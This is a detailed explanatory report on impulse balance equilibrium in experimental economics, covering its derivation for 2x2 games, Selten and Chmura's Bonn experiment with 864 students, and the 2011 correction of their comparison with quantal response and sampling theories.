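Selten and colleagues list the first balance point as 44.5, identical to the average bid, but their equation gives about 48. The theory still comes far closer to the average bids than profit maximisation does in all three conditions. These averages cover only 29 of the 54 participants. Selten and colleagues excluded the others because their most common bid matched a recognisable rule, such as maximising profit or never risking a loss. The theory therefore describes people who adapt to experience, and the experiment is weaker evidence of how well it predicts a whole population.

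Bids also moved in the predicted direction significantly more often than in shuffled data, which Selten and colleagues created by keeping each person's sequence of bids and shuffling the sequence of values. They needed this comparison because even someone who bids at random moves in the predicted direction 67 percent of the time when the lowest value is 1. After a high bid, for example, the next random bid is probably lower, and the theory probably predicts a lower bid too, because the high bid was probably above the firm's value.

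Axel Ockenfels and Selten applied the idea to auctions with rival bidders in *Impulse Balance Equilibrium and Feedback in First Price Auctions* (2002, published in 2005). In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the amount bid. A winner who learns the losing bids can see how much lower a winning bid could have been, which creates a downward impulse. Impulse balance therefore implies that announcing the losing bids reduces the seller's revenue, as it did in the experiment. Rational bidders would not respond to this information.

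### Security levels and the transformed game

A bid can be raised or lowered, but the strategies Up and Down in a 2x2 game are only labels and have no order. Selten therefore applied the theory to p_U, the probability of choosing Up. Impulses toward Up raise p_U, and impulses toward Down lower it.

To calculate the impulses, one must first define a loss, since a payoff of 4 points is not a loss in the ordinary sense. Selten and Chmura count any payoff below the player's security level as a loss, where the security level is the highest payoff that the player can guarantee with a pure strategy. They argue that it is natural to see anything lower as a failure, because the player could have had that amount whatever the opponent did.

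In game 3, player 1 earns 8 or 0 from Up and 7 or 10 from Down. Up guarantees 0 and Down guarantees 7, so player 1's security level is 7. Player 2 earns 6 or 7 from Left and 14 or 4 from Right. Left guarantees 6 and Right guarantees 4, so player 2's security level is 6.

In a completely mixed 2x2 game, the security level is always the player's second-lowest payoff, or the lowest if two payoffs tie for lowest. The two lowest payoffs can't belong to the same strategy, because the other strategy would then never be worse and the player would have no reason to mix. A player who avoids the strategy with the lowest payoff is sure to get at least the second-lowest. Each player therefore has at most one payoff that counts as a loss. In game 3, that payoff is 0 for player 1 and 4 for player 2.

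The next step halves the part of each payoff above the security level. If the security level is s, a payoff x above it becomes s + (x − s)/2, and payoffs at or below s stay the same. Player 1's 8 becomes 7.5 and 10 becomes 8.5. Player 2's 14 becomes 10 and 7 becomes 6.5.

| Transformed game 3 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 7.5, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Down** | 7, 6.5 | 8.5, 4 |

A star marks the payoff differences in the transformed game. Here c*_L = 7.5 − 7 = 0.5 and c*_R = 8.5 − 0 = 8.5, while d*_U = 10 − 6 = 4 and d*_D = 6.5 − 4 = 2.5. Halving never changes the order of a player's payoffs, so all four differences remain positive and the best replies form the same cycle.

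These differences are also the impulses. In each cell, one player has made the better choice and receives no impulse, while the other receives an impulse equal to the payoff they missed in the transformed game.

| Impulses in game 3 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | Player 2: 4 toward Right | Player 1: 8.5 toward Down |
| **Down** | Player 1: 0.5 toward Up | Player 2: 2.5 toward Left |

### Why halving gains makes losses count double

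In the bidding task, the loss was a separate term in the equation. In 2x2 games, halving the gains gives the same result as including a separate loss term.

In the original game 3, player 1 earns 0 by choosing Up against Right and misses a payoff of 10. The 0 is also 7 points below the security level, and adding this loss gives a total impulse of 17 toward Down. If player 1 chooses Down against Left, they earn 7 and miss 1 point, with no loss, so the impulse toward Up is 1. The impulses in the transformed game are 8.5 and 0.5, exactly half as large.

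This holds for any completely mixed 2x2 game. Suppose a player earned x and could have earned the higher payoff y. If x is at or above the security level s, both payoffs are in the halved range and the impulse in the transformed game is (y − x)/2. If x is below s, then y must be at least s, because only the lowest payoff can be below s. The impulse is then

s + (y − s)/2 − x = [(y − x) + (s − x)]/2.

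The first term in the square brackets is the missed payoff and the second is the loss. In both cases the impulse is half the sum of the missed payoff and any loss. Because every impulse is halved, the balance point does not change.

Selten and Chmura prefer the transformed game because either strategy in a 2x2 game can lead to losses. In the bidding task, losses came only from bidding too high, so it was obvious which side of the equation they belonged on.

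### The balance equations and their solution

Write p_D for 1 − p_U and q_R for 1 − q_L. Player 1 receives an impulse toward Down only when the players choose Up and Right, which happens with probability p_U · q_R. The impulse toward Up comes only from Down and Left, which has probability p_D · q_L. Player 1's impulses balance when

p_U · q_R · c*_R = p_D · q_L · c*_L.

In the same way, player 2's impulses toward Right and toward Left balance when

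p_U · q_L · d*_U = p_D · q_R · d*_D.

An impulse balance equilibrium is a pair (p_U, q_L) that satisfies both equations.

No solution has a probability of 0 or 1. If p_U were 0, the first equation would require q_L = 0, but the second would then become 0 = d*_D. If p_U were 1, the first equation would require q_L = 1, and the second would become d*_U = 0. If p_U is strictly between 0 and 1, setting q_L to 0 or 1 makes one side of the first equation zero and leaves the other positive.

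It is therefore safe to divide by any of the probabilities. Let u = p_U/p_D be the odds of Up against Down and v = q_L/q_R the odds of Left against Right. Also let

c = c*_L / c*_R and d = d*_U / d*_D.

Dividing the first equation by p_D · q_R · c*_R gives u = cv. Dividing the second by p_D · q_R · d*_D gives uvd = 1. Substituting cv for u in the second result gives cdv² = 1, so

v = 1/√(cd) and u = cv = √(c/d).

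Odds of u correspond to a probability of u/(1 + u), and likewise for v. The solution is therefore

p_U = √c / (√c + √d) and q_L = 1 / (1 + √(cd)).

Each completely mixed game has exactly one such pair, and finding it takes only a pocket calculator, whereas logit QRE requires a numerical search.

For game 3, c = 0.5/8.5 = 0.0588 and d = 4/2.5 = 1.6. Their square roots are 0.2425 and 1.2649, so the predicted p_U is 0.2425/1.5074 = 0.161. The product cd is 0.0941 and its square root is 0.3068, so the predicted q_L is 1/1.3068 = 0.765.

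Player 1's expected impulse is 0.161 × 0.235 × 8.5 toward Down and 0.839 × 0.765 × 0.5 toward Up. Both are about 0.32, so they balance. Player 2's expected impulses also balance, at about 0.49 each.

Both IBE probabilities are within about four percentage points of what people did in Bonn. QRE gives almost the same pair, (0.167, 0.763), when λ is 1, but setting λ near 1 requires looking at the data, while IBE needs only the payoff table. Without the extra weight on losses, IBE would predict (0.162, 0.659), so in this game the weight matters mainly for player 2.

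### How the own-payoff effect arises

In a Nash equilibrium, the odds of Up against Down are d_D/d_U, which depend only on player 2's payoffs. In IBE they are

√(c/d) = √[(c*_L/c*_R) · (d*_D/d*_U)].

The first ratio compares player 1's own regrets, and a larger c*_L makes Up more likely. The second ratio is the Nash odds for the transformed game. IBE takes the geometric mean of the two, so each player's choices depend equally on both players' payoffs.

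Suppose again that player 1's payoff for Up and Left rises from 8 to 12. The security level remains 7, so the transformed payoff rises from 7.5 to 9.5 and c*_L rises from 0.5 to 2.5. Player 1 now has more to regret after choosing Down against Left. The new value of c is 0.294, and the prediction becomes (0.300, 0.593).

| Payoff for Up and Left | Nash | QRE with λ = 1 | IBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (0.273, 0.909) | (0.167, 0.763) | (0.161, 0.765) |
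| 12 | (0.273, 0.667) | (0.240, 0.590) | (0.300, 0.593) |

QRE and IBE give almost the same predictions before the payoff change and still agree about player 2 afterwards, but the own-payoff effect is nearly twice as large under IBE. Player 1's initial reaction is stronger under QRE. If player 2 kept choosing Left as often as before, p_U would rise to 0.81 under QRE and to 0.49 under IBE. But QRE players also respond more sharply to changes in their opponents' behaviour, so player 2's adjustment reverses more of the increase.

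The same logic applies to player 1's other payoffs. If the payoff for Up and Right rises, choosing Up against Right causes less regret, so c*_R falls and p_U rises. Raising the payoff for Down and Left from 7 to 7.5 also raises the security level to 7.5. This lowers c*_L to 0.25 and raises c*_R to 8.75, so p_U falls to 0.118. Selten and Chmura prove that the own-payoff effect holds for every payoff in IBE, as it does in logit QRE.

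### Balancing regrets is not maximising payoffs

Unlike QRE, IBE does not assume that players are trying to pick the strategy with the higher expected payoff. For a fixed q_L, player 1's balance equation gives

p_U/p_D = (q_L · c*_L) / (q_R · c*_R).

If c*_L and c*_R are equal and player 2 goes Left 70 percent of the time, player 1 chooses Up 70 percent of the time, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. Player 1 would earn more by always choosing Up.

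Ockenfels and Selten (2013), in *Impulse Balance in the Newsvendor Game*, show that impulse balance can be far from the most profitable choice. A newsvendor has to order stock before knowing the demand, which in their experiment was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100. Each unit sells for 10, and unsold units are worthless. If a unit costs 2, the most profitable order is 80, because another unit is worth stocking as long as the chance of selling it is more than 20 percent. But after an order of 80, the newsvendor has unsold stock four times out of five, and often a lot of it. The downward impulses are then much stronger than the upward ones, and the two balance at an order of about 65.

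In the experiment, 340 people each placed 200 orders at one of eleven costs between 0 and 10. Overall, impulse balance predicted their average orders much better than profit maximisation did. Its total squared error was also smaller than that of a quantal response model, 3.75 against 5.23, even though Ockenfels and Selten had fitted the noise in that model to the same data. Impulse balance did worse at a cost of 5, where it predicts an order of about 45 but people stayed close to the profit-maximising 50.

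IBE has no parameter to estimate, which makes it as easy to use as Nash equilibrium. However, the double weight on losses and the use of the security level as the reference point are choices that could have been made differently. Selten and Chmura adopted the transformed game after it had worked better than the original payoffs in two pilot games, which they then excluded from their comparison of the theories. Pilot data therefore helped shape these choices, although they were fixed before the main experiment.

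IBE also requires players to know more than some other concepts. A player can learn which strategy pays better on average by trying both and remembering the results, without seeing the payoff table. Selten and Chmura note that this is enough for learning processes that lead to QRE. A player feels an impulse only by knowing what the other strategy would have earned in the round just played, which requires knowing the opponent's choice and one's own payoff table. Participants in Bonn had this information, but IBE gives no reason to expect the same behaviour from people who see only their own earnings.

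### Limits of the balancing argument

Play should settle where impulses balance because players respond to an imbalance in a way that reduces it. Suppose player 1's expected impulse toward Down is stronger than the one toward Up. Player 1 should then choose Down more often, which leaves fewer occasions to regret Up and more to regret Down, so the two impulses move closer together. Selten and Chmura call this "only a heuristic argument". It treats player 2's behaviour as fixed, although player 2 is adjusting at the same time, and it deliberately leaves out the dynamics, including how quickly and by how much each player changes.

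Selten and colleagues had proved a more precise result for one person choosing along a scale. In their model, a bid can move only one step at a time, and as it gets higher, a step up becomes less likely and a step down more likely. If the chances of these steps are proportional to the expected impulses, the most common bid in the long run is at or next to the balance point. The proof does not cover two populations reacting to each other. Even for one person, it describes the most common choice, whereas the experiments compare the theory with averages.

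People can follow their impulses in the short run without ending up where those impulses balance. In *Taming Selten's horse with impulse response*, Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025) simulated a three-person game using an explicit adjustment rule, under which players always moved one small step in the direction of their latest impulse. The simulated paths were close to real behaviour for 50 rounds. In longer sessions of 111 to 230 rounds, real players did not reach the balance point and mostly settled on choices that gave the group higher payoffs. This game differs from the 2x2 games covered here.

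The definition is also narrower than that of QRE, which applies to any finite game. Selten and Chmura consider only games without negative payoffs, because they expect that real losses would need separate treatment. When a player has two strategies, an impulse away from one can only lead to the other, but with more strategies it is not obvious where an impulse should go. A player who chose the worst of three options might feel pushed only toward the best one or toward both of the others. Selten and Chmura suggest a general principle that the expected impulses into each strategy should equal those out of it, except when there are no impulses out of it, as in a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. They sketch one version for games of any size but acknowledge that others are possible.

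## The Selten and Chmura experiment and its 2008 ranking

Selten and Chmura used the same data to compare impulse balance equilibrium (IBE), quantal response equilibrium (QRE), Nash equilibrium, and two theories in which players rely on small samples of past play. In the published results, IBE came first and QRE fourth, only slightly ahead of Nash. The QRE figures, which used a λ of 8.84, were wrong. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) corrected them in a comment also titled *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games* and found that all four alternatives to Nash performed about equally well.

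### Participants and procedure

The participants were 864 students at the University of Bonn, mainly in economics or law. They took part in 54 sessions of 16 people, and each session used only one game. Everyone kept the same role for all 200 rounds. The 16 people in a session formed two closed groups of eight, and the computer drew pairs only within each group. Participants knew that their opponents changed at random, but not that there were two groups. They probably believed that they had eight possible opponents, but they had four and met each one about 50 times.

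In a 2005 version of the paper, Selten and Chmura reprint the German instructions. The screen showed both players' payoffs, with the participant's own payoffs outlined. The row the participant chose turned red, and once the opponent had chosen, the cell with the resulting payoff turned yellow. After each round, participants saw the opponent's choice, the payoff, the round number and their total so far. They could take as long as they liked to decide but could not take notes or talk to one another.

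Each participant received €5 for coming and 1.6 cents for every point. Sessions lasted one and a half to two hours, and participants earned about €24 on average.

### Choosing and pairing the games

Six of the twelve games are constant-sum. Selten and Chmura wanted the Nash equilibria of these games to be spread widely over the square of possible outcomes. In every game, each player's two payoff differences add up to 11, so the Nash probabilities are all multiples of 1/11. They range from (1/11, 10/11) in game 1 to (5/11, 7/11) in game 6. All of them lie in the quarter of the square where p_U is below one half and q_L is above it, but swapping the rows, the columns or the players' roles produces equivalent games in the other three quarters. Selten and Chmura chose few games near the centre because the theories are hard to tell apart there.

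Selten and Chmura paired each constant-sum game with a non-constant-sum game. They made the second game by adding the same number to both of player 1's payoffs in the Right column and both of player 2's payoffs in the Up row of the first. For game 3, the number is 3 and the result is game 9.

| Game 9 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 8, 9 | 3, 17 |
| **Down** | 7, 7 | 13, 4 |

If player 2 goes Right, player 1 still earns 10 points more from Down than from Up. If player 1 goes Up, player 2 still earns 8 points more from Right than from Left. The other two payoff differences also stay the same, so Nash and QRE give the same predictions for games 3 and 9. IBE gives different predictions because player 2's security level rises from 6 to 7 and the added points change how much of each payoff counts as a gain. The players can also gain by cooperating, because their combined payoff is 20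 for Up and Right and 14 for Down and Left.

Selten and Chmura ran each constant-sum game with twelve independent groups and each of the other games with six, because they considered the constant-sum games more basic. The 108 groups made 172,800 individual choices in total. Selten and Chmura left out the two pilot games because those results had helped to shape IBE and one of the sampling theories, and counting them again would have given both theories an unfair advantage.

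### Two theories based on samples

In action-sampling equilibrium, which Selten devised, each player takes a random sample of the other side's past choices and plays the best reply to it. If both strategies are equally good replies, the player picks one at random. In game 3 with a sample size of seven, player 1 chooses Up only if all seven sampled choices are Left, because six Lefts and one Right give 6 points in favour of Up and 10 against it. This happens with probability q_L to the power of seven, where q_L is the probability of Left. Player 2 chooses Left if at least six of the seven sampled choices are Down. The theory therefore predicts a probability of 0.137 for Up and 0.753 for Left, the values that satisfy both rules.

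Players in this theory calculate and compare payoffs without error, but their behaviour is noisy because a small sample can be misleading. The theory also produces an own-payoff effect, but the prediction changes in jumps. Player 1's payoff for Up and Left would have to rise from 8 to more than 8.67 before the prediction changed, because only then would six Lefts in a sample of seven be enough to make Up the better reply.

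In payoff-sampling equilibrium, which Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1998, each player takes one sample of their own payoffs from each strategy and chooses the strategy with the higher total. With six trials of each strategy in game 3, if all six trials of Up were against Left, player 1 chooses Up when at least five trials of Down were also against Left, and picks at random when exactly four were, because both totals are then 48. In all other cases player 1 chooses Down. The published prediction is (0.152, 0.773).

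Payoff sampling and action sampling require different information. A payoff-sampling player needs to remember only what each strategy has earned. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2020) describes action sampling as plausible for people who know the payoff table and can think strategically, but do not know exactly how often others choose each action. The participants in Bonn had the information both theories require.

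Selten and Chmura first chose a sample size of seven for action sampling because George Miller's 1956 paper had put the capacity of short-term memory at about seven items. They then tried every size from two to ten and reported that seven fitted their data best. This figure later turned out to be wrong. Chmura and colleagues give the best size as 12, which is larger than any size tried in the 2008 paper. For payoff sampling, Selten and Chmura tried sizes from one to ten and found that six fitted best.

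### Measuring how far a theory misses

For each group, Selten and Chmura calculated the squared distance between a theory's prediction and the frequencies in that group:

(f_U − p_U)² + (f_L − q_L)².

Selten and Chmura averaged the squared distance over all the groups that played a game, and then averaged the results over the twelve games. Every game therefore counts equally, although the constant-sum games had twice as many groups as the others. A smaller mean squared distance indicates a better prediction.

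No theory can reduce this distance to zero, because groups playing the same game behave differently and a theory makes only one prediction per game. In the twelve groups that played game 3, the frequency of Up ranged from 8 to 23 percent and the frequency of Left from 70 to 87 percent. The mean squared distance for each game is therefore the sum of two parts:

- The sampling variance is the average squared distance of the groups from their own mean. It is the same for every theory.
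- The theory-specific part is the squared distance between that mean and the prediction.

In game 3 the sampling variance is 0.0052. The mean of the twelve groups is (0.163, 0.793), and the Nash prediction is (0.273, 0.909), so the theory-specific part for Nash is about 0.110² + 0.116², or 0.0256. For IBE, which predicts (0.161, 0.765), it is 0.0008. Adding the sampling variance gives totals of 0.0308 for Nash and 0.0060 for IBE. The totals in the 2008 paper are each 0.0013 higher, which does not change the ranking.

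### What people chose

This table gives the average frequencies in all twelve games as pairs (p_U, q_L), with the Nash and IBE predictions. Game 7 is the partner of game 1, game 8 of game 2, and so on.

| Game | Observed | Nash | IBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.079, 0.690) | (0.091, 0.909) | (0.068, 0.580) |
| 2 | (0.217, 0.527) | (0.182, 0.727) | (0.172, 0.491) |
| 3 | (0.163, 0.793) | (0.273, 0.909) | (0.161, 0.765) |
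| 4 | (0.286, 0.736) | (0.364, 0.818) | (0.259, 0.710) |
| 5 | (0.327, 0.664) | (0.364, 0.727) | (0.297, 0.628) |
| 6 | (0.445, 0.596) | (0.455, 0.636) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 7 | (0.141, 0.564) | (0.091, 0.909) | (0.104, 0.634) |
| 8 | (0.250, 0.586) | (0.182, 0.727) | (0.258, 0.561) |
| 9 | (0.254, 0.827) | (0.273, 0.909) | (0.188, 0.764) |
| 10 | (0.366, 0.699) | (0.364, 0.818) | (0.304, 0.724) |
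| 11 | (0.331, 0.652) | (0.364, 0.727) | (0.354, 0.646) |
| 12 | (0.439, 0.604) | (0.455, 0.636) | (0.466, 0.604) |

These figures come from Chmura and colleagues because the 2008 paper contains two misprints. It lists the observed frequency of Up in game 3 as 0.198, but the twelve group frequencies in the 2005 version average 0.163. It also lists the IBE prediction for Up in game 1 as 0.088, but the formula gives 0.068.

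Nash equilibrium is inaccurate mainly in predicting player 2's choices. In all twelve games, player 2 chose Left less often than Nash predicts, by 3 percentage points in game 12 and by 34 in game 7. Nash's average error is 12.6 points for player 2 and 3.9 for player 1. IBE's average error is 3.6 points for player 2 and 3.2 for player 1, so nearly all of its advantage over Nash comes from predicting player 2 better.

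IBE predicts average behaviour more closely than Nash does in ten of the twelve games. The exceptions are games 6 and 9. In game 6, both predictions are close to what people did. In game 9, the frequency of Up ranged from 10.5 to 41.3 percent across the six groups. The sampling variance was the highest of any game, and Selten and Chmura think this probably explains the unusual result.

### The published ranking

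Averaging the distances that the 2008 paper lists for each game gives the following results.

| Theory | All games | Constant-sum | Other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBE | 0.0096 | 0.0101 | 0.0092 |
| Payoff-sampling, sample size 6 | 0.0101 | 0.0073 | 0.0130 |
| Action-sampling, sample size 7 | 0.0118 | 0.0095 | 0.0142 |
| QRE, λ = 8.84 (later corrected) | 0.0276 | 0.0242 | 0.0311 |
| Nash | 0.0320 | 0.0289 | 0.0350 |
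| Sampling variance alone | 0.0059 | 0.0062 | 0.0057 |

The theory-specific part is 0.0037 for IBE and 0.0260 for Nash. Taking square roots gives a typical distance between the prediction and the average behaviour in a game of about 6 percentage points for IBE and 16 for Nash.

Selten and Chmura compared the theories two at a time with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to find out whether chance could explain the order. For each of the 108 groups, they calculated how much closer one theory came than the other. They ranked these differences by size, regardless of which theory was closer, then added up the ranks in favour of each theory. Large differences therefore count more than small ones. This is useful because the theories make similar predictions in games near the centre, so chance can easily determine which one comes closer.

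The three newer theories, IBE, payoff-sampling equilibrium and action-sampling equilibrium, all fit the data better than QRE and Nash, and the differences were highly significant. IBE also fit better overall than action-sampling equilibrium. Payoff-sampling equilibrium did not differ significantly from either of them, so its true rank among the three could be first, second or third. In the second hundred rounds, payoff-sampling equilibrium fit slightly better than IBE.

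The overall ranking did not hold in both kinds of game. IBE was significantly better than payoff-sampling equilibrium in the games that were not constant-sum, but significantly worse in the constant-sum games, where action-sampling equilibrium also had a smaller average distance than IBE. In the 2005 version of the paper, which left out payoff-sampling equilibrium, IBE was significantly better than each of the three other theories in both kinds of game. The claim that IBE is the best single theory was therefore already weaker in 2008 than in 2005, before anyone had corrected the QRE figures.

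Even with a λ of 8.84, QRE did significantly better than Nash in the test, because its small departures from Nash were usually in the right direction. But Selten and Chmura call the difference "substantially insignificant". The λ was so high because of a mistake in their calculations, though they suspected it was because a single value had to fit many different games. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti 2021) gives the correct best-fitting value as 1.05, close to the λ of 1 in the worked example of game 3.

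Selten and Chmura deliberately used a single λ for all twelve games. Earlier studies had reported much better fits for QRE, but they had estimated λ separately for each game. A theory of a 2x2 game has only two frequencies to predict, so in Selten and Chmura's view, estimating a new parameter for every game "does half the job". The argument is sound, and it applies equally to the sample sizes in the sampling theories, which they also kept the same in all games. However, QRE and the sampling theories each had one parameter fitted to the data they were supposed to predict, while IBE and Nash had none, so IBE's performance is more impressive than it appears from the distances alone.

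### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

Most earlier experiments with such games were shorter and had the same people play several games. Goeree and colleagues' study of generalised matching pennies, for example, had 40 rounds. Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx ran games for 150 rounds, but only one was a completely mixed 2x2 game, and each person played seven games. What people learn in one game can affect how they play the next, and results from the same person in different games are not independent. In Bonn each person played one game in one group, so the 108 observations are independent. In their 2011 reply to the correction, Selten, Chmura and Sebastian Goerg also stress the experiment's wide variety of games and large number of rounds. The data are public, under the title *Replication data for: Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, so other researchers can check the calculations.

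All the participants came from one university, and most studied economics or law. Some had probably learned about Nash equilibrium in class, which would, if anything, have moved their play closer to the Nash prediction. But the experiment cannot show whether other kinds of people would settle at the same frequencies, and the results from Tsinghua University are a reason not to assume they would.

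Mistakes also cost players little money. At the average frequencies in game 3, player 1 lost about 1.3 points, or 2 cents, by choosing Up instead of Down. Someone who chose Up 16 percent of the time earned about 67 cents less over the whole session than someone who always chose Down. Average earnings in that game were about €27. People might choose more carefully with more money at stake, but the twelve games give little information about this because each player's payoff differences add up to the same total in all of them.

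Choosing few games near the centre made the theories easier to tell apart, but it also made the average gap between them larger than a more even selection would have. Games 1, 2 and 7 account for about 60 percent of the total squared distance for Nash. IBE's advantage over Nash does not depend on these three games, since IBE is also closer to the data in seven of the other nine.

The games are less useful for distinguishing the newer theories from one another. In game 4, for example, IBE predicts (0.259, 0.710) and payoff-sampling equilibrium predicts (0.285, 0.726), a difference of less than three percentage points for either player. Selten and Chmura found it hard to explain why theories based on such different principles agree so closely. They thought the agreement might be peculiar to the games they had chosen, and called for experiments that could separate the theories better.

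## The 2011 correction and what the corrected data show

Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2009) reanalysed the Bonn data in *A Correction and Re-Examination of 'Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games'* and found errors in the published comparison. The American Economic Review printed their comment in April 2011, followed by a reply from Selten, Chmura and Sebastian Goerg. The two sides agreed about the errors and about Nash equilibrium, but disagreed about how to rank the other four theories and whether a theory should have a parameter fitted to the data.

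### The errors and the new estimates

The most important error was in λ, the precision parameter of quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Selten and Chmura gave its best-fitting value as 8.84 in the 2005 version of their paper and again in 2008, but the correct value is 1.05. The best sample size for action-sampling equilibrium also changed, from 7 to 12. Noti used both corrected values in later work and credits them to Brunner and colleagues. For payoff-sampling equilibrium, the 2008 paper used a sample size of six, and none of the new estimates was higher than six.

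Suppose one strategy has an expected advantage of half a point, which was worth 0.8 cents in Bonn. A player with a λ of 8.84 chooses it 99 percent of the time, and a player with a λ of 1.05 chooses it 63 percent. The first player is almost a perfect maximiser, which is why the published QRE predictions were so close to Nash equilibrium.

Because of that closeness, Selten and Chmura put Nash and QRE in one group in 2008 and the three newer theories in another. They considered it very important that both established theories failed even in constant-sum games. After the correction, only Nash equilibrium fails in those games.

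Brunner and colleagues concluded in the published comment, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, that Nash clearly fits worst and the other four theories perform about equally well. They had called it surprising that four such different models came so close in accuracy. In their reply, Selten, Chmura and Goerg accepted the corrections and thanked the critics. Selten and Chmura wrote that they "deeply regret their computational mistakes".

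### Recomputing the errors with a lower λ

Anyone can check the effect of the correction with the published averages. The figures below were calculated for this report, with λ = 1 for all twelve games. That value was chosen for illustration, not as the best fit, but 1.05 gives almost the same results.

In game 1, player 1 chose Up 7.9 percent of the time and player 2 chose Left 69.0 percent. With a λ of 8.84, QRE predicts 7.0 percent Up and 88.2 percent Left, which is off by 19 percentage points for player 2. With a λ of 1, it predicts 4.3 percent Up and 62.8 percent Left. The error for player 2 falls to 6 points, while the error for player 1 rises from about 1 point to 4.

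The table gives the theory-specific part of the mean squared distance, with each game weighted equally. The action-sampling row uses Chmura and colleagues' predictions for the corrected sample size, and the payoff-sampling row uses the predictions from 2008.

| Theory | Constant-sum games | Other games | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse balance (IBE) | 0.0037 | 0.0035 | 0.0036 |
| Action-sampling, sample size 12 | 0.0013 | 0.0059 | 0.0036 |
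| Payoff-sampling, sample size 6 | 0.0011 | 0.0073 | 0.0042 |
| QRE, λ = 1 | 0.0023 | 0.0075 | 0.0049 |
| QRE, λ = 8.84 | 0.0177 | 0.0254 | 0.0216 |
| Nash | 0.0225 | 0.0292 | 0.0258 |

Lowering λ reduces the error in QRE by more than three quarters. The typical distance between its prediction and average behaviour falls from about 15 percentage points to 7, compared with 6 for IBE and 16 for Nash. Other low values of λ also improve the fit. The overall error is 0.0149 with a λ of 0.5 and 0.0095 with a λ of 2, both much lower than with 8.84.

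Action-sampling equilibrium also fits better after its correction. Its overall error was 0.0058 with a sample size of seven, and with a sample size of twelve it equals IBE's to four decimal places. IBE therefore no longer has a clear lead over either of the sampling theories, and its lead over QRE is no longer large.

In constant-sum games, QRE has a smaller average error than IBE, but game 1 accounts for most of the difference. IBE predicts that player 2 will choose Left 58 percent of the time in that game, which is 11 percentage points too low. Without game 1, the average errors are 0.0017 for QRE and 0.0020 for IBE, which are too close to support a ranking.

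IBE's advantage is more widespread in the nonconstant-sum games. Its predictions are closer to the data than QRE's in games 7 to 10, and the two are nearly tied in games 11 and 12. QRE must make the same prediction for both games in a pair, but in games 7 to 10 player 1 chose Up three to nine percentage points more often than in the matching constant-sum games. IBE predicts an increase in all four.

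Even a perfect theory would not have an error of zero in this table, because the average of six or twelve groups differs from the true long-run frequency by chance. Judging by how much the groups varied, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.0006 in the constant-sum games and 0.0011 in the others. The two sampling theories come fairly close to that level in the constant-sum games. In the other games, even IBE has about three times the chance error. None of the four theories describes all twelve games correctly.

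### What the new tests show

Brunner and colleagues had objected to the assumptions of the Wilcoxon test used in the 2008 paper, so Selten, Chmura and Goerg used a Fisher-Pitman permutation test. The test measures how much closer one theory came than the other in each of the 108 groups and adds up these differences. If the theories were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. A computer therefore reverses the signs at random many times and counts how often the total is at least as large as the real one. If that rarely happens, the real total is unlikely to be due to chance.

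The test uses the sizes of the differences, while the Wilcoxon test uses only their ranks. Selten, Chmura and Goerg say it does not need the assumption that the critics had questioned. It still requires some symmetry, though, because reversing signs at random makes sense only if equally good theories would produce differences spread symmetrically around zero.

All four alternatives did significantly better than Nash equilibrium, overall and in each kind of game. The next table shows where the other three did significantly better than QRE. A lower percentage means stronger evidence, and researchers usually require 5 percent or less.

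| Compared with QRE | All games | Constant-sum games | Other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBE | No significant difference | No significant difference | Better, 0.1 percent |
| Payoff-sampling | Better, 5 percent | Better, 0.1 percent | No significant difference |
| Action-sampling | Better, 10 percent | No significant difference | No significant difference |

QRE did not outperform any of these three theories in any comparison. IBE and the two sampling theories did not differ significantly from one another overall, but IBE did better than both sampling theories in the non-constant-sum games and worse than both in the constant-sum games.

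IBE has the lowest overall error in the recomputation, but the overall test favours only the sampling theories over QRE, probably because the two weight the data differently. The recomputation counts each game equally, while the test counts each group equally, and the constant-sum games had twice as many groups. If each group counts equally, the recomputed errors are 0.0028 for action-sampling, 0.0031 for payoff-sampling, 0.0036 for IBE and 0.0040 for QRE. IBE's lead over QRE nearly disappears because the constant-sum games, where IBE does worse, now have twice the weight. Neither weighting is obviously right, so a ranking that depends on the choice is not very robust.

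Selten, Chmura and Goerg admit that neither test separates the four theories strongly, but they call the claim that there is no difference "exaggerated". They say that, among the theories with a parameter, the results clearly favour the two sampling theories over QRE, and that IBE, which has no fitted parameter, does at least as well as QRE. The claim about IBE follows from the tests. The claim about the sampling theories is too strong for action-sampling, whose advantage over QRE reaches only the 10 percent level. With five theories and three sets of games there are thirty pairwise comparisons, and a few could reach that level by chance.

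Brunner and colleagues' summary is also defensible as a description of how large the differences are. Adding the sampling variance of 0.0059 to the recomputed errors gives mean squared distances between 0.0095 and 0.0108 for the four alternatives, and 0.0317 for Nash. By this measure, the four alternatives differ much less from one another than from Nash.

The Bonn researchers later described the results similarly. Chmura and colleagues acknowledge "some flaws" in the 2008 paper and no longer claim that IBE is the best of the five. They write that IBE performs as well as QRE and that both sampling theories perform better.

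### One λ for all games or one for each

The corrected λ of 1.05, like the faulty 8.84, is a single estimate for all twelve games, so the correction does not depend on whether researchers may fit λ separately to each game. But that choice affects how to interpret other studies in which QRE fits well.

The argument for a single λ is that a stationary concept should predict behaviour in a new game from its payoff table alone. If λ can differ between games, QRE gives only a curve of possible outcomes until someone collects data to estimate λ. Selten and Chmura therefore treated λ as a constant of human behaviour. They added that QRE could become much more powerful if someone found a way to calculate λ from the payoffs.

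Chmura and colleagues repeat the 2008 paper's objection that separate estimates make the task too easy. Statisticians can penalise a model for extra parameters, but twelve separate values of λ would require a large penalty when the data consist of 24 average frequencies.

In the recomputation with a λ of 1, QRE has its largest errors in games 7 and 9. Fitting λ separately would give about 0.6 for game 7 and about 2.7 for game 9, and would reduce the errors from 0.0136 to 0.0058 and from 0.0118 to 0.0033. IBE has errors of 0.0063 and 0.0083 in these games without using the data. QRE with a separate λ would therefore roughly match IBE in game 7 and beat it in game 9, but these λ values can be chosen only once the data are known.

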